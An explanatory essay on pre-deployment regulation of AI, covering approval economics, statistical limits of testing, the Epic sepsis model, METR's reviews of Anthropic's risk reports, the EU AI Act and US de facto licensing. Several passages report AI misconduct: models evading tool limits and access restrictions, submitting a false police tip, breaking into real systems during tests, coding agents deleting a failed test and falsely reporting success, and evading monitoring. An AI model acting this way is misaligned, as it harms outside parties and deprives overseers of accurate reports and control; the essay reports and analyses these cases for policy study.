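A regulator doesn't have to rely on a single decision at release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that a company can test before release and that everyone keeps learning about afterwards. Someone has to decide when to give up on testing, when to release the product and when to withdraw it.

Without regulation, the company in the model releases immediately and never withdraws its product, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one. This assumption is too pessimistic for most real companies, which lose customers when their products fail, but it is close to the truth when the people harmed aren't the customers. The regulator can make the company pay for harm, order bad products off the market, or require approval before release.

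The best mix depends on who gets the benefits of a good product:

- If the company captures most of the benefit, it is too willing to go on testing a poor product in the hope of approval. The regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level for society and add liability, so that the company gives up sooner.
- If most of the benefit goes to other people, as with a vaccine that also protects those who don't take it, the company has too little reason to pay for tests at all. The regulator should then drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient.

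Real rules partly follow this pattern. In Henry and colleagues' comparison, ordinary products depend mainly on liability, drugs mainly on trials, and aircraft on both, with fairly lenient approval. They mention that American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, far less time than a new drug needs. Two of those aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The threat of liability evidently wasn't enough to prevent the crashes, although liability can make a company pay afterwards.

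In the model, withdrawal stops the harm. Withdrawing an AI system can't do that once its weights are public, so a regulator loses one of the three tools and has to rely more on approval. In other cases, withdrawal is possible but expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study that case in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* and work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

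Requiring approval also changes what companies do before a product is approved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would, so the company tests more. A drug company also wants approval for its next product, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust. That incentive could be strong for AI companies that release several models a year.

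### Why companies choose a different date

A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will count €200 million of damage as €20 million. Releasing the health adviser now is then worth €76 million to the company and testing it first about €71 million, so the company releases it now, even if nobody there is reckless or mistaken about the risk. For society, the values are still €40 million and €64 million, so testing first is better.

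Companies may also adopt AI first where it is most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all uses of AI would slow adoption everywhere without ensuring that the dangerous uses came last. They suggest keeping AI out of the sectors where it could do most harm until the risk has fallen, and letting companies in other sectors choose freely. The EU AI Act also singles out high-risk uses, but it generally sets conditions for them rather than a waiting period.

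Competition can favour early release even when a company must pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the provider of the health adviser would lose half its market to a competitor during the year of testing. Testing first is then worth 32 to the provider (0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 100), while releasing now is worth 40.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the danger of a catastrophe wouldn't stop such a race. If AI that can do everything people can do goes wrong, the company or country that came second suffers as much as the one that came first. Each competitor therefore faces the same danger whether it wins or loses, so only the prize for winning affects its decision. Making companies liable or having them share the prize would change their incentives, but a frightening accident would not.

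Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster would end the profits of both. The companies race if the risk is low, but hold back without any government telling them to if it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible.

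The two models differ over what happens when one competitor slows down. Tan assumes that the other goes ahead anyway, so slowing down prevents nothing. Fudenberg and Koh let each company see and respond to what the other is doing, so one company's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest AI models, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. This gives governments a reason to demand information about AI models in internal use, even if they don't want to control releases.

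AI companies move faster because they are racing each other and because they don't bear all the harm they may cause. These two causes have different remedies, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that which one matters more depends on the size of the danger. The race is the main cause if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the harm that labs don't bear matters more on average if the chance is 25%.

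### What the sums leave out

Nobody knows how likely a new AI system is to be harmful. Drug regulators have a good idea of which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and long experience of measuring them. Regulators have nothing comparable for frontier AI, which is one reason Carpenter and Ezell consider it a poor fit for drug-style approval.

The rule can still help if the answer is the same over a wide range of guesses. With damage of €200 million, the health service should test first if it thinks the chance of harm is more than about 6%, so two experts who put it at 10% and 50% would both test first. They would disagree if the damage were €20 million, because the threshold would then be about 38%.

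Besides releasing now or waiting, a lab can put more resources into safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making better models. In the model, moving some of the customers' share to safety research early on cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. The remaining risk is still enormous, so this would hardly remove the case for delay, but a year's delay should be compared with other ways of reducing risk as well as with immediate release.

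Finally, the rule adds everyone's gains and losses together. A health service that released the adviser might save a million patients a little time and badly harm a few hundred others, and the total wouldn't show that the people harmed were not the ones who benefited. The service could give more weight to harm to people who gain nothing from the system. In the example with damage of €20 million, releasing now is the better choice if a euro of harm counts the same as a euro of benefit, but the service should test first if harm counts three times as much.

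## Can trustworthiness be shown before deployment?

In the health adviser example, testing first was worthwhile largely because the imagined test caught 80% of harmful systems. Whether a real test can do as well depends partly on how often the fault appears. A few hundred trials will usually expose a common fault, but even millions may not expose a rare one.

### The rule of three

Suppose software fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that software with that failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

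e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The driver-assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed was aiming for at most one failure in 100 million hours. To show that, one car would have to run for about 34,000 years without failing (last row of the table).

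Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also explains this figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

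The figure depends on whether one counts deaths or fatal crashes. The blog Driverless Future argued that RAND should have counted fatal crashes, because one crash can kill several people, and arrived at 291 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better cars about 44. Chance can easily move a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of ten or eleven is only just large enough to be convincing. Even over 5 billion miles, cars that really were 20% safer would show a convincing gap only about half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises the bell-curve approximation behind such figures as inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes another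 method for up to ten fatal crashes.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show before sale that self-driving cars are safe enough. Waymo's crash record comes from years of running a self-driving taxi service, so it wasn't available before deployment.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, replied that nobody builds a car that way, and that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose their other evidence makes them 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than a human driver and leaves a 10% chance that it is twice as dangerous as one. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be almost 99% sure that it is ten times safer. If they had started at 50%, the same miles would bring them to only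 89%.

So a company can establish more before release than the mileage suggests, but it needs separate evidence for the initial 90%, from simulations, component tests and analysis of what could go wrong. A safety case is one way to set out that evidence so that others can criticise it.

### Why good results may not carry over

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of later use and that the product stays the same. For AI, both assumptions are often false.

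A large test may include few people from some of the groups affected. If skin-cancer software makes no serious mistake on 3,000 patients, a hospital can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 for patients like those. If only 60 of them had dark skin, the hospital can rule out only a rate above 1 in 20 for patients with dark skin. A hospital where most patients have dark skin would therefore learn little from the test.

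People also put products to new uses. An employer might test an assistant on drafting emails and then connect it to the payroll system, where a misunderstanding could send someone's wages to the wrong account instead of just spoiling an email. The model hasn't changed, but the original test didn't cover what it can now do.

If a provider updates its model every month, 3,000 failure-free trials of the January version don't count as trials of the February version. The provider can repeat the trials or argue that the update couldn't have affected the result. Arguing takes less work but is riskier, as the engineers found when they gave their underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the tests.

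Other harms become noticeable only at scale. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that about one in 1,300 involved a distortion of reality, such as false information that the user believed. A tester who read 1,000 typical conversations would have a 46% chance of seeing no such case. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 7,700 cases daily.

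Some effects of scale don't appear in individual cases, however many a tester reads. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's hiring software can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in her field uses the same software, she may be unable to find work. A test at one company would give the same result in both situations.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which supplies electronic health record software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers published a large study of its accuracy.

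Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried out that check in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found a 63% chance that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%.

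They also looked at what would happen if the hospital sent an alert whenever the score reached a level within Epic's recommended range:

- The model would have flagged about 7,000 hospital stays, or 18% of the total.
- Only 12% of those flagged had sepsis.
- It would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%.
- It would have picked out only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, and these were the patients it could have helped most.

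Epic objected that the study didn't account for the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. This is a fair objection about the alerts, since a hospital can choose a different threshold. But changing the threshold only reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse, and doesn't make the model better at distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't.

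Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the score depend less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The antibiotics change matters because a model can look accurate by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such signs helped the Epic model at Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using its scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

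The Epic model is better evidence that hospitals relied on the wrong test than that tests before deployment don't work, though people often cite it as proof of the latter. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, a failure so common that a hospital could have found it by running the model on a few hundred of its own past cases, without risk to any patient. Instead, the hospitals had a figure from the seller, based on other hospitals' patients and a different definition of sepsis.

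### What tests can establish about frontier models

Researchers know what to count when they test a sepsis model, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that they have to decide which ones to test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

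The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap". A model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, and some go out of date or end up in the model's training data. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

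Safety tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. A regulator therefore can't correct for the gap between tests and real use by simply assuming that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggest.

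Short access and a shortage of hard tasks also limit what testers can find out. METR, the outside evaluation group, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR would have needed more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR had access for ten business days and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

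### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, was unlikely. The argument has roughly three parts: the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, Anthropic's checks would probably have revealed seriously harmful goals, and the company's monitoring and security would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

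In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards.

The reason METR found most convincing was that a model lacks the ability to do the harm. A bank might similarly argue that a new clerk won't empty the vault because he doesn't know the combination. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether he is honest or whether the cameras work, and it stops being true once he learns the combination. Because companies keep making models more capable, METR's most convincing reason is also likely to be the first to stop being true.

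Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The more likely a test is to miss danger, the less a reassuring result shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the checks never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the checks catch 80% of dangerous models, but only to about 8% if they catch 20%.

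Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May 2026 about another part of Anthropic's case, the risk from AI that automates research. It found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. METR got much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

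Outsiders can't easily check that judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Readers therefore mostly have to trust METR, whereas readers of a drug trial can look at the data and disagree with the conclusion.

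Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to verify safety claims. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that company claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If she is right, nobody yet knows how to meet a legal requirement to prove that a model is safe against loss of control. Lawmakers could treat that as a reason to reject such a requirement or as a reason to block the models' release.

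### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic described a set of failures that happened during its own testing and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
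- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police complained that nobody told them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal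 evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

The earlier incidents were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. As is normal for such tests, the models also lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. Testing a model's most dangerous capabilities may therefore put outsiders at greater risk than ordinary use of the released model. Anthropic argues that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody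 tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

These cases partly support testing, since Anthropic learned about faults that it could then try to fix. But the people whose systems the models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test. Testing a model with a working internet connection can hurt people outside the company, though advocates of safety before deployment usually assume that testing can't.

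### Risks before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a check at release can come too late. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense because those products are mainly dangerous to the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, for three reasons:

1. Someone could steal it. Once the developer has trained the model, its weights are a file that a spy or criminal could copy. Testing the model before release does little to prevent that, and cancelling the release doesn't remove the danger.
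2. Employees could misuse it, for example to gain power or to attack someone, before the public knew that it existed.
3. The model could pursue goals of its own during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company.

METR therefore wanted companies to forecast dangerous abilities before training a model, test for them before using it widely inside the company, and secure the weights first. It also wanted them to disclose more about unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers.

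The argument was partly a forecast in 2025, but internal use has since become much more important. Anthropic's August risk report covers a model, known only as "Model 2", that was then available only inside the company and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A regulator that looked only at public releases would have missed Anthropic's most capable model. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

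Checks at release are still useful. METR calls them probably necessary because they can stop the public from using a model for cybercrime or to learn how to build weapons of mass destruction. The argument also doesn't apply to most AI products. Thieves who stole skin-cancer software could do little harm with it, so the hospital's patients lose nothing if the first outside check comes just before the sale.

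### Should oversight move to behaviour in use?

One response to the limits of testing is to rely on it less. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, a commentary in Fortune, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) argues that regulators should judge AI mainly by what it does in use. He reasons that a test of capabilities would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. Nobody can anticipate every harm a person might do either, so the law punishes crimes instead of locking up everyone who is able to commit one. He proposes a "safety management system" with continuous independent assessment, duties that grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and legal protection for companies that report incidents and fix them quickly.

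Stoica also co-founded several AI companies, including Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. But his argument about unforeseeable uses is sound, and evidence from use can be very informative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted every test.

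The comparison with prison is weaker, because keeping a product off the market doesn't take away anyone's liberty, though it does deprive people who would have benefited from it. Societies also restrict some capabilities before anyone has been harmed. For example, people may not stockpile explosives at home, and they need a licence to drive or practise medicine. Stoica accepts this and would keep testing before release as a "baseline". The disagreement is therefore about how demanding the baseline should be and how much to rely on it.

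The case for a demanding test before deployment is that it can expose common failures, even though it can't rule out rare ones. Three hundred trials can't show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, but they have a 95% chance of exposing one that happens once in a hundred. The coding agents' misbehaviour, at 2%, was common enough for 150 realistic trials to have a 95% chance of revealing it. The difficulty would be making the trials realistic, and records of real sessions can help.

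Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August because the company had overlooked the batch of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It had missed the fourth break-in even though it was searching its own records for something it already knew to look for. A benefits agency is even less likely to notice honest claimants who give up without appealing, unless it looks for them.

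Oversight after deployment also requires someone who can act on the findings. A hospital can quickly switch off a sepsis model, but nobody can withdraw published model weights or undo an epidemic. For irreversible harms, a pre-deployment test that catches only a minority of dangerous models may be more useful than an excellent record of what went wrong.

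## What must developers show before release today?

A test before release protects the public only if somebody has to run it and somebody can act on a bad result. Laws on AI often require the test without giving anyone the power to act on it. Suppose a provider's skin-cancer software misses 30% of melanomas on dark skin. What happens next depends on the kind of rule:

- Under a disclosure rule, the provider has to publish the figure if it has one.
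- Under a testing rule, it has to measure the figure, but it can sell the software anyway.
- Under a conformity assessment, it has to show that the software meets the legal requirements, and it often judges this for itself.
- Under approval regulation, it has to give the results to a regulator, who can keep the software off the market.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, required testing and a regulator's power to veto a release strengthen each other. A regulator who needs the results to make a decision has good reason to check how the company ran the tests, and the company has good reason to run them properly because it can't sell without permission. A testing rule without a veto creates much less of this pressure. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since repealed, made developers report certain test results, but no official could refuse a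 release because of them.

### Do frontier models meet the conditions for approval?

Approval works for drugs partly because drugs are fairly easy to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval possible and check whether frontier models meet them.

A drug regulator knows what it is approving because the molecule is the same in every pill, which also lets researchers combine results from thousands of patients. A frontier model keeps changing as its developer updates it, customers train it further and other companies connect it to new tools. It isn't clear which of these changes should count as a new product and need a new approval. If every change does, the regulator will receive thousands of applications, but if none does, a company could get a harmless version approved and add dangerous abilities later.

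Drug regulators know which harms to look for, and they usually have trials large enough to estimate how often those harms occur. People who test AI mostly look for harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. They think this limitation may be the most important obstacle to approving AI models the way drugs are approved. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that it is still a serious obstacle two years later.

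An AI company can test a model on its own computers and outsiders may never find out, whereas a drug company can hardly run a trial in secret, because it has to register the drug and needs doctors and patients to take part. Close supervision also takes a lot of people. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even drug companies escape some supervision. Five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

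A secret drug is also hard to sell, because insurers won't pay for it. For now, training a frontier model is hard to hide too, because it takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice. That could change if better methods let small groups build such models cheaply, or if developers moved the work to countries with weaker rules.

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition that the regulator knows which companies to regulate. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, although many more can modify a model whose weights are public.

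Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of AI approval. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Under a 1906 law, the government could remove drugs only after they were on sale, and the government began reviewing them before sale in the 1930s. Registration then made trials much easier to observe, so a law can create some of the conditions it depends on. Rules that require only registration or reporting might prepare for AI approval in the same way. Carpenter and Ezell admit that if regulation proceeds in steps, the worst harm could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

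### How does a high-risk system reach the EU market?

The EU's AI Act requires evidence before sale, but seldom a regulator's permission. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who must assess a high-risk system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
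| Medical devices, toys and other products with their own EU safety laws | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to check products. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority checks it instead.

For hiring software, the procedure has five steps:

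1. The provider decides whether the software counts as high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants does. A provider may think that its tool is exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must still register the tool. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed dropping this registration in 2025, and the EU's legislators refused.
2. The provider collects evidence that the software meets each of the Act's requirements, from risk management to accuracy, and records it in technical documentation.
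3. The provider checks its own work. It compares its quality management system and its documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it really developed the software the way the documentation describes.
4. The provider declares "on its sole responsibility" that the software complies, in the words of INNOQ's *Annex VI*, a copy of the legal text. It then adds the CE mark, registers the software in an EU database and can start selling it.
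5. After the sale, the provider monitors the software and reports serious incidents. If it modifies the software substantially, it has to repeat the assessment. Software that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes the first time.

The software can therefore start ranking applicants before any official has read the documentation. An authority can later request the documentation, order the software off the market, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. These penalties give an honest provider a reason to be careful, but they can be imposed only after somebody notices a problem. That can take a long time when buyers have only the seller's figures, as it did with the Epic sepsis model.

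A practical argument for self-assessment is that Europe has few bodies able to assess AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist.

Before first using a high-risk system, a public agency such as a benefits office must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and report the results to an authority. This assessment is the only document in the process that starts from the people affected. But the agency is assessing its own plans, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment.

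A July 2026 amendment makes the assessment of one small group of systems more like approval by a regulator. Some large technology companies sell high-risk systems built on their own general-purpose models, or run them on very large online platforms. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for it, although notified bodies carry it out and the provider pays. This will mainly affect biometric systems, because most listed uses need no outside assessment.

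### Why did the EU postpone these duties?

The duties for hiring software and the other listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The regulation's two main reasons are that neither the national authorities nor the technical standards were ready. According to the European Commission, when a provider follows an official standard, the burden of proof shifts to the authorities. Without standards, each provider would have to decide for itself how accurate its system must be, and could be fined for guessing wrong.

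To catch up, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025, in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the formal vote. They hoped to finish the standards by the end of 2026. However, the standards on accuracy and robustness are well behind the others, and the Commission must review each standard before it has legal effect. The new dates don't depend on the standards, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are late again, unless legislators postpone the duties a second time.

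Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin won't have to comply until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type of product, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without an assessment. An applicant in 2031 could miss out on a job because of software that nobody assessed under the Act, though data protection and discrimination law would still protect her.

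This exemption spares companies from recalling products that may work well. But it also gives a provider a reason to rush a product out before the deadline and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, so a benefits agency could run an existing fraud score for almost four more years before these duties apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a later date, December 31, 2030, for existing AI components in some of the EU's own large IT systems.

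According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models still apply from their original dates. Since August 2025, providers of the largest models have had to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Office doesn't approve models before release, but the Commission can restrict or recall them afterwards.

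Since December 2, 2026, the July regulation has also banned the sale of AI systems designed to make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or any images depicting child sexual abuse. The ban also covers a general image generator if it can easily produce such material and its provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. So legislators were willing to impose conditions on existing products when they thought the harm was bad enough, and they could have done the same for hiring software.

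### From voluntary tests to a withdrawn model

The American government still has no law that lets it approve AI models, but by July 2026 it was deciding when some models could be released to the public.

On May 5 CAISI, the government's testing office, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, reports that the office had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed. The agreements gave CAISI access to models but no power to block their release. Kevin Hassett's suggestion that models might have to be "proven safe" would have added that power.

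The president's executive order of June 2 rejected that idea. It set up a voluntary framework and stated that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains how the framework is supposed to work. The government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers. The developer can then give officials up to 30 days (90 in an earlier version of the order) to examine a model before sharing it with trusted partners. General release usually comes after the partners have had access, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

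Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly released version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they returned on July 1.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want this to become the "long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. By then, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier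 AI* (2026).

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a "de facto" licensing system in the legal publication Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). He sets out the argument in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The export controls showed developers what could happen to a company that released a model the government objected to, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a "request" two weeks later. Once the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a company planning its next launch could reasonably assume it needed permission, even though no single step had created a licence.

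People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. When the president signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that it would amount to involuntary preapproval, and by the end of June judged that prediction correct.

The main argument against calling it licensing is legal. A commentary on Just Security argues that the president can't create a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A developer that ignored a request wouldn't be breaking the executive order, but it would be taking a large commercial risk. The government had used a different power, export controls, to take models away from the public within days, and a company deciding whether to launch has little reason to care which law the government would use.

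So the government has something like a veto, but not the known set of tests that approval regulation also needs as a basis for decisions. A developer that doesn't know what would satisfy the government has more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to improve its own tests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst kind of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts only after release. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way.

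The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it, which makes the problem worse. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still couldn't say which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. In November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

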